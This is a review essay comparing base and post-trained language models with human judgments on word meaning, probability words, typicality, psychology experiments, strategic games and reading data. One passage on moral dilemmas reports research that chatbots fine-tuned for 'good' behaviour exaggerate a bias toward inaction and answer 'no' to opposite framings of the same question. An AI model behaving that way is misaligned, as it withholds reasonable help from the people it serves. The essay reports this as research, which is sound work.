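To judge an insurance dispute, a model has to know what a word means, but it also has to follow the policy, apply it to the facts and sometimes interpret a negation, and it can fail at any of these steps. Psychologists have simpler tests of word meaning, in which people say which of two words is closer to a third, which colour a word brings to mind, or what percentage they would attach to "likely". Few researchers have given such tests to models before and after post-training, and their results are mixed.

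### Which of two words is closer?

In one of these tasks, people see an anchor word and choose which of two other words is closer to it in meaning. For "cat", most people choose "meow" over "rat". *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 open models with people on 2,539 of these triplets. The human answers came from an existing dataset of judgments by 1,322 raters, with at least 17 judgments per triplet.

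In the main test, the researchers did not ask the models anything. They fed each word to a model on its own and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers that represent the word inside the network, at every layer. They counted the model as choosing the option whose activations pointed in a direction closer to the anchor's, by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²).

A model's score is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the human majority's, measured at the model's best layer. The average person agrees with the majority 82% of the time. The 32 models include 14 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version.

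| Pairs | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, four sizes (Alibaba) | 66–67% | 78–80% |
| Minitron 4B (Nvidia) | 59% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 77% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 2B (Google) | 77% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, three sizes (Meta) | 78–81% | 80–82% |
| OpenELM, four sizes (Apple) | 77–82% | 77–81% |

The score rises in ten pairs, stays level in two and falls by one point in two. The average rises from 74% to 80%. With 2,539 triplets, each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the two falls could easily be chance, but the Qwen and Minitron gains are much too large for that.

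Those large gains may come partly from the text around the word rather than from its meaning. The base models received the bare word, while the post-trained models received it inside a chat template, the markers that set off a user's message. Transformers, the type of network behind all these models, often process the first token of a text in an unusual way, and a bare word may be in that position. Running the post-trained models on bare words would show how much of the gain comes from the template.

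A model's answers can also differ from what its activations suggest. Linhardt and colleagues put the question in words only to the post-trained models, with the two options in random order. The smallest Llama's replies matched the human majority 48% of the time, no better than guessing, although its activations matched it 80% of the time. Apple's models never replied in the required form. For larger models the two figures were close. Both were 82% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and they were 82% and 83% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. The activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's base version scored 81%, so the model seems to have kept what it had learned about these words through post-training and used it in its replies. But without replies from the base models, the study can't show whether post-training made the answers better or worse.

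Among their errors, all the base models matched "cat" with "rat", "dryer" with "dishwasher" where people chose "lint", and "surfboard" with "toothbrush" where people chose "pier". Linhardt and colleagues tentatively suggest that models match words by the type of thing they name, while people often match them by association. Post-training did not remove this pattern, since the activations of every post-trained model also gave the wrong answer for "surfboard". The question doesn't specify a kind of similarity, so the majority's choice is not the only sensible one, and someone who picks "rat" has not misunderstood the word "cat".

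The researchers also tested whether the models could tell which triplets divide people. For each triplet, they took the gap between the two vote counts as a fraction of all votes and compared it with how clearly the model's activations favored one option. The correlation was below 0.4 for every model, and larger models did no better. Noise in the human votes explains some of this weakness. With 17 raters, a triplet on which people in general are evenly split would still show a gap of about 0.2 by chance. This noise limits how high any model's correlation could go, but the limit is probably above 0.4.

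Base and post-trained models did about equally badly at this. Models that matched the majority more often also tracked disagreement better (the correlation was at least 0.93 in both groups), so these results show no sign of a trade-off between the two.

Two small reasoning models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen's mathematics models on output from its R1 model, behaved differently. Their activations scored only 64% and 71%, but after reasoning at length, the larger one matched the majority in 80% of its written answers. Linhardt and colleagues think such a model may depend less on having the answer ready in its activations, because it can work it out as it writes. They also point out that the base models' focus on mathematics could explain the low activation scores, so these results aren't clear evidence about reinforcement learning.

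### Do simulated speakers differ as real ones do?

A model can give the majority's answer without reproducing the differences between speakers. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) used models to simulate groups of people and compared the variety in those groups with the variety among real people.

In their first task, people went through 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and picked the colour they associated most with each by clicking on one of 88. They answered twice for each word, in separate blocks, which helps distinguish two reasons why answers might vary. Everyone may share the same vague idea of what colour an obligation is, or each person may have a firm idea that differs from other people's. If the idea is shared and vague, one person's two answers will differ from each other as much as from a stranger's. If the ideas are firm and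 different, a person's own two answers will be closer together. People's answers fit the second explanation better.

Murthy and colleagues turned this contrast into a score for each word. Write ΔE for the perceived distance between two colours. Then

d = average over speakers of |ΔE(own two answers) − ΔE(different speakers' answers)| / √2.

The human average is 15.8, with a 95% interval from 15.2 to 16.6. The models typed colour codes instead of clicking, and each produced two answers per word for 150 simulated speakers.

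The second task used questions about ten animals and ten US politicians, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A statistical clustering method then estimated the probability that a group holds more than one concept of the same thing. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, so even a word like "penguin" may not mean quite the same to everyone.

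No model reached the human score on colours, and only a few reached it on similarity. Models with preference training showed less variety than those without it, though not consistently among the Gemma models. In Murthy and colleagues' regressions, preference training lowered the colour score by 0.495 and the probability of more than one concept by 0.079. Both effects are statistically clear, but the first is only about 3% of the human score. Since the researchers describe every model's colour score as low, preference training appears to account for only a small part of the shortfall.

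The models also failed to show more variety for politicians than for animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that this is because developers target political concepts more heavily in preference training. But the failure was fairly general across models, so that can't be the whole explanation.

The study says less about base models than its title might suggest. These are the five pairs, all with 7 billion parameters:

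| Without preference training | With preference training | Relation | Colour results for both | Similarity results for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openchat | Starling | second built on first | yes | yes |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | separate versions of one base | yes | yes |
| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | separate versions of one base | yes | yes |
| Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2-Chat | second built on first | no | no |
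| Tulu 2 | Tulu 2-DPO | second built on first | no | yes |

Llama 2 was the only base model, and Murthy and colleagues dropped it from both analyses because too many of its replies were unusable. The remaining comparisons are mostly between instruction-tuned models and preference-trained ones. In two pairs, the models also had different instruction data, which could itself change how varied their answers are. Openchat, from which Starling was made, had already been trained with a form of reinforcement learning. Llama 2-Chat was the only model trained on human preferences. Every pair with results for both models used preferences from AI judges, so the study provides no paired evidence about human feedback.

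The colour score can also be high when speakers don't differ in how they understand a word, because the formula, as it stands, takes an absolute difference for each speaker separately. Suppose every speaker has the same idea of a word and picks at random between two colours 40 units apart. Half of them repeat their first choice, a distance of 0, and half switch, a distance of 40, while the average distance between speakers is 20. Each speaker's own distance is then 20 away from that average, and the score is 20/√2, or about 14, which is close to the human figure. A model that always gives the same colour scores 0. The lower scores after preference training could therefore reflect sharpening alone, rather than the loss of a range of viewpoints.

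More variety can also make the match worse. In the 2024 version of *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, the human answers for "skin" were mainly lighter tones, as one might expect from a Western sample. Openchat and Starling gave a wider range. Someone who wants a model to represent all English speakers might prefer that, but under distributional match it counts as an error relative to this survey.

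### GPT-3 before and after human feedback

Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, reached a more favorable conclusion about preference training. They compared OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model with an instruction-tuned version and one trained with RLHF. Two of their three tasks concern grammar more than word meaning. The subject–verb agreement task has people choose between verb forms, and they sometimes make mistakes when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. The acceptability task has them judge whether a sentence sounds right. The third task, event knowledge, is closer to ordinary meaning because it tests what people find plausible in everyday situations.

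The RLHF version gave significantly more human-like answers, and it also made more human-like errors. If RLHF had only made GPT-3 better at following instructions, one might expect fewer errors of every kind, including the ones people make. The increase in human-like errors suggests that the model's judgments moved towards people's. But the base model may already have absorbed the same tendencies from human writing, and RLHF may have made them visible by getting the model to answer the question put to it, as one would expect on the elicitation theory.

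Contreras Kallens and colleagues also found that the RLHF model's uncertainty was closely tied to variation between people. This finding and that of Murthy and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a model can be more uncertain about the questions that divide people more and still produce far too little disagreement on all of them. Suppose that 10%, 30% and 45% of people give the less popular answer to three questions, and that a model gives those answers probabilities of 0.1%, 3% and 20%. The model's uncertainty rises with people's disagreement. But if the model simulated a hundred people answering the first question, they would probably all agree, whereas about ten of a hundred real people would give the less popular answer.

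OpenAI replaced these models long ago and never released their weights, so outsiders can't confirm that the three versions differ only in post-training. The argument still gives a reason to expect preference training to help, because human choices between replies contain information about human judgment that next-token prediction might not pick up. It's unclear whether the choices in today's preference data contain that kind of information about word meaning, especially when an AI model makes them.

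### Words for chances and amounts

Words such as "likely" and "most" make differences easy to see because people can attach numbers to them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, each of 11 expressions conveys, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked about each expression ten times and compared the average answers with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people.

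The models ranked the words in the same order as people and came very close to the human figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated most other words somewhat higher than people did. This gap may have been larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but only by about two points, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

The models also give opposites more symmetric values than people do. If "likely" and "unlikely" were perfectly symmetric, their average values would add up to 100. The table shows how far the sum falls short.

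| Pair | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | 2 | 0.1 |
| very unlikely / very likely | 7 | 4.3 |
| improbable / probable | 16 | 8.8 |
| unlikely / likely | 15 | 4.3 |

When people give one percentage for rain that is "likely" and another for rain that is "unlikely", the two sum to about 85 on average. The models' scale is more regular than people's usage.

The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The average is a poor summary of people's answers here, because one group places the word near zero and another near fifty. If the groups sat at 5 and 50, an average of 37 would put about 70% of people in the higher one. A model that always answered 50 would then agree with that majority and disagree with the other 30%. The models tested disagreed with one another about "possible" more than about any other word.

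When Petridis and colleagues asked for a short explanation along with the number, most models became more self-consistent but differed more from each other. An explanation therefore makes a chatbot's answer look more settled without bringing it closer to a consensus, even among chatbots. Petridis and colleagues also cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher number to the same expression when they treat the accompanying statement as true, a bias much larger in models than in people.

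Each of the 19 models appears in only one version, so none of these differences can be attributed to post-training. Published comparisons of a base model with its own chat version are hard to find for probability words, vague quantifiers, category typicality and rated word norms. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, found that the models of the time had trouble matching probability words to the probabilities people agree on, such as a median of 90% for "highly likely". Fine-tuning on the task improved the models substantially, but unlike ordinary post-training, it was aimed at the meanings of these words.

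Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) studied quantifiers in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They showed pictures of squares and circles to 240 people, 40 in each of six languages, and to five models that accept images. Each participant chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, then estimated the proportion of squares. The estimate makes it possible to distinguish a counting mistake from a difference in how a participant uses the word.

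In all six languages, people's use of "most" peaked when they thought that 91% to 100% of the objects were squares. For two reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Zhipu's GLM-4.6V, it peaked somewhere between 51% and 70%, which fits the textbook definition of "most" as more than half. People and models had the same four options, so the lack of an "all" option doesn't explain the difference.

The reasoning models were much closer to people in estimating the proportions than the three general chat models. The slope relating the true number of squares to the reported number differed from the human slope by 0.11 for the reasoning models and 0.44 for the others. But counting well did not make the reasoning models use "most" as people do. This fits the idea that their extra training on checkable problems taught counting and not usage, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training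 because the five models come from different families.

Paired tests of base and chat models are scarce because researchers often choose formats that suit only chat models. *VAQUUM* (2025), a study of vague quantifiers, found moderate correlations with human judgments for three instruction-tuned models in a multiple-choice test. It also included BLIP-2, but did not report that model's multiple-choice results because it had not been instruction-tuned. Murthy and colleagues similarly left Llama 2 out of their analyses.

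### Typical members and typical events

People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Psychologists have collected such typicality ratings since the 1970s, and *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1,049 rated items in 34 categories from three classic studies. For more than 40 models, the paper correlated the human ratings with how close each item's representation was to that of its category name.

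The correlations were mostly below 0.2. Llama 3.1 70B scored between 0.12 and 0.16 on the three datasets, while Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. The models did better at sorting items into the right categories. They can classify robins and penguins as birds, but their representations contain little information about which is the better example of a bird.

Shani and colleagues' typicality results look worse than the results of Linhardt and colleagues, whose base models often came close to the average person. But choosing between "watermill" and "fingerlike" as a match for "waterwheel" is easier than ranking birds by how typical they are. Shani and colleagues' main figures also come from the input layer, before the model has done any processing, though the layers that separated categories best did no better on typicality. Their typicality results include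 no pairs of base and post-trained models. They also followed one base model, OLMo 7B, through 57 stages of pretraining, and it reached about 80% of its final agreement with human categories in the first 10% of training. Models therefore learn the broad boundaries of everyday categories long before post-training begins.

Asking models for typicality ratings gives higher correlations with people's ratings than deriving the ratings from the models' representations. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, summarise earlier work in which older language models reached correlations of 0.24 to 0.41 with people, and ChatGPT reached 0.60 to 0.64. The rise may not be due to post-training, because the figures come from different studies with different materials, and ChatGPT was also a far larger model with newer training data.

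Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as kinds of dog or pasta, and had models do the same. About 18% of the items from Llama 3.1 70B, which did best on this measure, did not occur in a large collection of Italian text. Many of these items followed the pattern of a real name. One was *abete rosso di California*, a "red California fir" that doesn't exist. A model can evidently form names the way Italians do without keeping to the names they use.

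Listeners also draw conclusions from a speaker's choice to mention something. Linguists call a conclusion that goes beyond the literal words an implicature, as when "some circles are blue" suggests that not all of them are. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested whether models, like people, infer how usual an event is from the way someone brings it up in conversation. In some contexts people inferred that the event was typical, and in others that it was unusual. Only 6 of 28 combinations of model and prompt produced both kinds of inference, and 4 of those 6 used larger models prompted to reason step by step. Model size and step-by-step reasoning seem to matter a good deal for this skill, so it is risky to generalise from the 7-billion-parameter models used in most of the paired comparisons.

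Plenty of human data is available for better tests. *Rated word norms* are collections of average human ratings for thousands of words on qualities such as concreteness, pleasantness or funniness. *Machine individuality* (2026) used 14 sets of norms to compare models, including one with ratings of 13,915 English words from 1,827 people. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) proposed such norms as a general test of agreement with people, and noted that leading chat models such as GPT-4 had already done well on several of them. In free association tests, people give the first words that a cue brings to mind. For *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024), Abramski, Improta and colleagues collected answers from three models to about 12,000 cues that people had already answered. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language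 Models* (2026) compared 211 students with six models on figurative language, but all six were instruction-tuned. Adding the base versions of the open models would have made it a paired comparison.

### Does majority agreement rise while variety falls?

Together, *Cat, Rat, Meow* and the conceptual-diversity study suggest that post-training improves agreement with the majority and reduces the variety of answers. Sharpening alone could produce both effects. In the first section's invented example, 70% of people say yes. A single sampled answer matches that majority 62% of the time for the base model and 98% for the chat model. The chance that two simulated speakers disagree falls from 47% to 4%, compared with 42% for two real people. The chat model agrees with the majority more often but is much worse at reproducing how often people disagree, though it may have learned nothing new about the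 word.

Greater confidence in the same choices can't explain the gains in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, however, because Linhardt and colleagues compared base and post-trained models without sampling and looked only at which option was closer in the activations. If the gains hold up once the input format is the same, they reflect a change in how the models represent words. Murthy and colleagues instead measured the spread of sampled answers, and mostly compared two kinds of post-trained model. Neither study measured both majority agreement and variety in the answers of the same base and chat models.

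The insurance disputes are closer to such a test, and only some models show the division there. In Purushothama and colleagues' results, OLMo fits the division, but Llama 70B, whose base version had barely distinguished between the disputes, improved on both measures. So whether post-training worsens a model's match with the spread of human answers depends partly on the base model. A base model that is too undecided can improve on both measures, but if it already matches the share of people giving each answer, becoming more certain can only worsen that match.

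The triplet data would allow a direct test on word meaning, because they already record how people split on each of 2,539 choices and the models are open. A researcher could give the same pairs of models a few worked examples, so that the base models understand the format, and measure the probability each model assigns to each option. Majority agreement and log loss could then be calculated from the same answers, which would show whether higher majority agreement comes with worse log loss.

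## Does post-training make models worse at predicting human behaviour in general?

The evidence against post-training is clearer across a wide range of psychology experiments than it is for judgements about words alone. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base and post-trained models on Psych-201, a collection of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. Researchers from many institutions contributed the data, which cover gambles, memory, moral dilemmas, language and other topics.

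Each transcript records one person's whole session as plain text, with the instructions, the items and the responses. In one, the participant is told to press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it doesn't. The participant presses E for "bloodshed" and R for "bunkpunk", but also R for "seaplane". A model reads the transcript from the start and assigns a probability to each response the person gave. The model's score is the average negative log-likelihood of those responses, which is the log loss from the first section applied to one person at a time. When the model predicts the tenth response, it has already read the first nine and can use them.

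The "seaplane" response shows that this score favours models that give more probability to people's mistakes. If a base model gave that response a probability of 10% and a chat model gave it 2%, their losses would be 2.3 and 3.9. Someone who wants to simulate people should want a score that does this. But when the question is what a word ordinarily means, mistakes are mostly noise, as when 5% of Tobia's respondents denied that cars are vehicles.

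Binz and colleagues tested three families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, on participants set aside for testing. The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison, whether that version was an instruction-tuned model, a reasoning model or a vision model, which also accepts images. The best score was 1.557, from the older Qwen2.5-72B, which means it typically gave a person's actual response a probability of about 21%. Alibaba has not released base models that large for its latest generations, so newer ones could not be tested at that size.

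### How large the effect is

Binz and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, which in its usual form is

d = (mean loss of post-trained model − mean loss of base model) / standard deviation of the losses.

They calculated d for each experiment and then averaged over experiments. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, and nearly all of these averages are below that. If losses were normally distributed, d would also give the chance that a random loss from the post-trained model is higher than a random loss from the base model. That chance would be 50% if d were 0.

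| Comparison with the base model | Average d | Chance that the post-trained loss is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Vision models | 0.07 | 52% |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.11 | 53% |
| Reasoning models | 0.14 | 54% |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 0.02 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.04 | 51% |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 0.13 | 54% |
| Qwen3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.16 | 55% |

These percentages can understate how consistently the base model does better, because they compare randomly drawn losses, while the researchers scored both models on the same responses. Some human responses are far easier to predict than others, which makes the standard deviation large and d small. If the standard deviation were 0.3 nats and post-training raised the loss on every response by 0.033, d would be only 0.11, although the base model would be better on every response. The post-trained model would give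 a probability of 48.4% to a response that the base model gave 50%. That difference is far too small to notice in one answer, but it matters more to a researcher who simulates thousands of participants, because a consistent error does not average out.

More worryingly, the gap between Qwen base models and their instruction-tuned versions grew from one generation to the next, even as the base models improved. The instruction-tuned models may also have improved, but more slowly. The gap grew most between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, around the time that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became popular, according to Lambert's chronology. Reasoning models also have the largest average gap of the three kinds of model. But Alibaba changed more than one thing between generations, and a trend in one company's models can't show which change was responsible.

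In the earlier word-similarity results, the large gains that Linhardt and colleagues found for Qwen were all in Qwen 2.5 models, which came out before the gap in Psych-201 widened. The gains may not hold for newer models.

### More certainty is not the whole explanation

Sharpening alone can raise a chat model's loss where people disagree, as the first section showed. To test whether this could explain their results, Binz and colleagues measured accuracy (how often a model predicts the response correctly) on experiments with a fixed set of options.

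On the first section's invented item, where 70% of people say yes, the base model and the chat model both favor "yes". If the favored answer is used as the prediction, both models predict a random person correctly 70% of the time. If the researcher samples answers instead, the more certain model produces "yes" more often and is correct about 69% of the time, compared with 55% for the other model. Extra certainty alone should therefore leave accuracy unchanged or raise it. But the post-trained models were less accurate, so post-training must have changed which answer they favored on some items.

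Binz and colleagues conclude only that certainty is not the sole cause of the higher loss. Their test doesn't show how much of it comes from certainty and how much from changed answers. One could measure this by softening each chat model's probabilities by a single factor, chosen to minimise its loss on some of the participants, and then comparing it with its base model on the others. Any remaining gap would come from which responses the model gives higher probability rather than from its general level of confidence.

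Accuracy here is a similar measure to majority agreement, so this result conflicts with the previous section, which suggested that majority agreement rises while variety falls. But the two measures aren't identical. In many Psych-201 experiments, each participant has seen different rewards or made different earlier choices, so there is no majority answer for a model to match.

### Which of the language tasks concern word meaning

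Post-training did the most harm in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, and in reasoning. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a heatmap with an average d of 0.18 for psycholinguistics, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest this is because base models are models of human language, so they should do especially well on language tasks, and later training gives them a different objective.

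The "psycholinguistics" category, however, covers quite different tasks. It contains 16 of the roughly 110 experiments that Psych-201 adds to its predecessor, Psych-101, and these vary in how directly they concern meaning.

| Relation to word meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Direct | three kinds of similarity judgment (semantic, relational and visual); free word association; negated adjectives such as "not unreasonable"; quantity words; probability words |
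| Partial: what a speaker means in context | "or" and "some"; two further tests of pragmatic inference; general pragmatic understanding; acceptable substitutes for a word; associations with whole texts |
| Little or none | whether a string of letters is a word; grammaticality; text comprehension |

About half of these tasks are therefore closely related to ordinary meaning, including some kinds that otherwise lacked paired comparisons, such as quantity and probability words. But the published average combines them with the other tasks. If the 0.18 came from these 16 experiments alone, and the three tasks in the last row had a d of 0.6 each, the other 13 would average only about 0.08. The effect on word meaning could equally be well above 0.18. Psych-201 is public, so anyone with the computing power could calculate the average for the first row alone.

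Even then, the participant's earlier answers would be in the transcript. Someone who has rated 50 pairs of words has shown whether they use the top of the scale and how much weight they give to association. A base model, trained to continue documents, may simply be better at picking up these habits, which is a different skill from knowing how ordinary speakers use a word. Binz and colleagues also showed the transcripts to post-trained models as plain text, because those models predicted less well in the usual chat format.

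### Strategic games and the textbook exception

A second large comparison, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), found an even more lopsided advantage for base models, but also a clear exception. It tested 120 pairs of open models on 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller describes a product over 20 rounds, and the buyer decides each time whether to believe the description. The negotiation game is about the price of a single item. The fourth kind consists of two classic games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, each played for ten rounds. In both, each player picks one of two options, and the payoff depends on both choices.

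The researchers gave each model the rules and the history up to a decision, then read off the probabilities of the permitted answers and rescaled them to add up to 1:

p(accept) = p("accept") / Σ p(d), summed over the permitted answers d.

They correlated this figure with what people did, coded as 1 for accepting and 0 for refusing, and compared the two models in each pair. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained models did better when the researchers repeated the test on one-shot games, in which people choose once and never meet the other player again, and on choices between two lotteries.

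| Decisions | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-option games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-option games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

A count of wins measures how consistent an advantage is but not its size, which varied widely. In bargaining, the typical gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the repeated two-option games, the gaps were only 0.04 and 0.11 respectively. Binz and colleagues found their smallest average effect in economic games, which is compatible with a ten-to-one ratio of wins if base models often win by a small margin.

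The 235 comparisons are fewer than half of the 480 possible with 120 pairs of models and four kinds of game. Shapira and colleagues left out a pair if either model gave the permitted answers less than 80% of its probability, or if neither model's correlation with people reached 0.3. Base models still won most comparisons at every cutoff they tried. Qwen models account for 97 of the 235, and closely related models are not independent evidence, so the reported p-value (below 10⁻⁴⁰) makes the result look more certain than it is. The direction is hardly in doubt, though, since base models came out ahead across all 23 model families. They also won about five to one when both models received the same prompt format.

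Shapira and colleagues explain the exception by distinguishing normative theories, which describe how people should act, from descriptive theories, which describe how they do act. Raters in preference training tend to approve of replies that are cooperative, fair or correct, so the training should move a model towards normative answers. Real players bluff, hold grudges and punish opponents even when this lowers their own payoff. Over several rounds, this behaviour moves them further from what normative theory prescribes, but the post-trained model still predicts that they will follow it.

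They tested this on the one-shot games, using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated at 0.62 with the equilibrium. Predictions from post-trained models correlated at 0.41 with it on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. So post-trained models were closer to the theory in games where the theory predicts people fairly well, which would help them predict people's choices better than base models do. This exception also counts against the idea that post-training merely damages models, because a damaged model should do worse everywhere.

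The advantage even reverses within the same games. In the first round, before there is any history, the post-trained model won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, the base model won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Of the first-round leads, only the one in bargaining is clearly beyond chance, but the later shift toward the base model is large in all three games.

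This change fits the normative account, but it also fits a simpler explanation. From the second round on, the transcript contains the person's own earlier choices, and a base model may be better at continuing a record of someone's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour departs from a norm. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from modelling the opponent, using the history or dealing with unfamiliar sequences. The simpler explanation would also account for the Psych-201 results, since nearly every response there follows a long personal history. Scoring only each Psych-201 participant's first response would be an easy way to test this explanation.

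The two studies partly overlap, because Psych-201 includes the repeated two-option games that Shapira and colleagues used and the source of their one-shot games. In all the multi-round games, participants played against language models. The experimenters either gave the opponent a human name or said that it might be artificial, so participants probably behaved much as they would with another person. However, their opponents' moves may have been unusual.

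Some shifts caused by post-training are not towards textbook answers. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes University College London research on moral dilemmas. People are somewhat biased towards inaction, and the research suggests that chatbots exaggerate this bias. For example, if a roommate needs help while you are on an important call, a chatbot may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it, although no moral theory recommends both answers.

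### Reading times, eye movements and brain scans

Researchers had already compared base and post-trained models on how people read. These studies are from 2023 and used models that are now several generations old. They rely on a quantity called surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | the words before it).

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. People tend to read more slowly at words with higher surprisal, so if a model's surprisal values predict reading times well, its word probabilities resemble readers' expectations in at least one respect.

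Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested 26 models on two sets of English reading data, one from eye tracking and one in which people pressed a key to see each word. For each model, they fitted one regression that predicted reading times from word length and frequency alone, and another that also used surprisal. The model's score was how much surprisal improved the fit. They repeated this with two forms of entropy, which measure how uncertain the model is about the next word.

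In this study's five Llama 2 and Falcon pairs, the post-trained model predicted reading times better than its base model in eight of ten comparisons that used surprisal and seven of twenty that used entropy, or half overall. Kuribayashi and colleagues say the effect had no consistent direction. Binz and colleagues cite the study as evidence that base models predict reading times better, but the paired results are much less clear. The Falcon models, which had only supervised instruction tuning, tended to improve, while the Llama 2 models, which had been through RLHF, more often got worse. This may be a harmful effect of RLHF, but the two families differ in many other ways.

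The paper's stronger claim depends on a trend among base models, in which those that are worse at predicting the next word tend to fit reading times better. Post-training made the models worse at next-word prediction, so according to this trend their fit to reading times should have improved more than it did. In 32 of 34 cases, the post-trained model fell below the trend line, meaning that it fit reading times worse than a hypothetical base model with equally poor next-word prediction. When each post-trained model is compared with its own base model, the results are evenly split between better and worse fits.

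The trend is a reason not to treat reading times as a test of meaning. In the eye-tracking data, OPT with 125 million parameters scored 15.65 and OPT with 66 billion scored 10.30, yet the smaller model is a worse guide to what a word like "landscaping" means. Part of the reason for the trend is that large models predict rare words too well. As *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) explains, their surprisal at these words is low, while people still slow down when they reach them.

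Later work has done more to improve the method than to retest chat models against their base models. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) confirmed that, beyond a certain point, better language models predict reading times worse, and found that training a model directly on reading data improves the fit. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes recent evidence that surprisal from a model's inner layers can fit reading times better than surprisal from its final layer. Fast measures, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word, match the shallower layers best. The 2023 comparison used only the models' final predictions, and comparing inner layers might give a different result.

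*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also compared readers' eye movements with a model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier words when it processes a new one. The study used the first Llama models and the backward eye movements of 52 native and 56 non-native speakers of English. A score of 100% means that a model predicts a reader's eye movements as well as the average of that reader's group does. For native speakers, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 53.0%, and its two instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna, scored 52.5% and 51.9%. The 65-billion-parameter base model scored 64.1%. Instruction tuning therefore lowered the score by about a point at most, while greater size raised it by about 11. All the models, tuned or not, were closer to the non-native readers, whose eye movements followed simpler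 patterns.

Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, reached the opposite conclusion about several of the same models. They tested how well a model's activations predicted brain activity in scans of people reading or listening to stories and sentences. Across 25 models, instruction tuning improved the correlation by an average of 6.2%. Some of that gain came from the extra training text, since a Llama model trained on the same examples without the instructions also improved, though by less. Some of the larger models, including Llama, gained little or nothing, possibly because they were already near the limit set by noise in the scans. Instruction tuning generally did not improve predictions of reading times.

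These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since both found changes close to zero for the Llama models. They differ in which part of a model they compare with people. Activations can carry useful information about a sentence that does not show up in the model's next-word probabilities. The choice also matters for brain scans, which larger models match better than smaller ones when Aw and colleagues use activations, but worse when other researchers use surprisal.

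### From choices and reading to judgments of meaning

Asking a chat model whether a canoe is a vehicle is more like the one-shot games than the repeated ones, because there is a single question, no opponent and no record of earlier answers. If the pattern Shapira and colleagues found extends to words, post-trained models should do well on such questions. The larger Llama models' gains on the insurance disputes fit that prediction, as does Contreras Kallens and colleagues' finding that RLHF made GPT-3's language judgments more human-like. In Psych-201, by contrast, the largest loss after post-training was in psycholinguistics, but the models could draw on each participant's earlier answers. Until someone isolates the effect of those answers, the loss is only moderate evidence about how a model answers a single question from a judge.

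If a dictionary or textbook definition corresponds to the equilibrium, the normative account predicts that post-training will help with words that people use more or less as defined, and hurt where usage departs from the definition. Some of the errors in the previous section fit this pattern, such as the reasoning models' textbook use of "most" and the chat models' overly symmetric values for "likely" and "unlikely". But those studies didn't include base models, so the errors might have been there before post-training.

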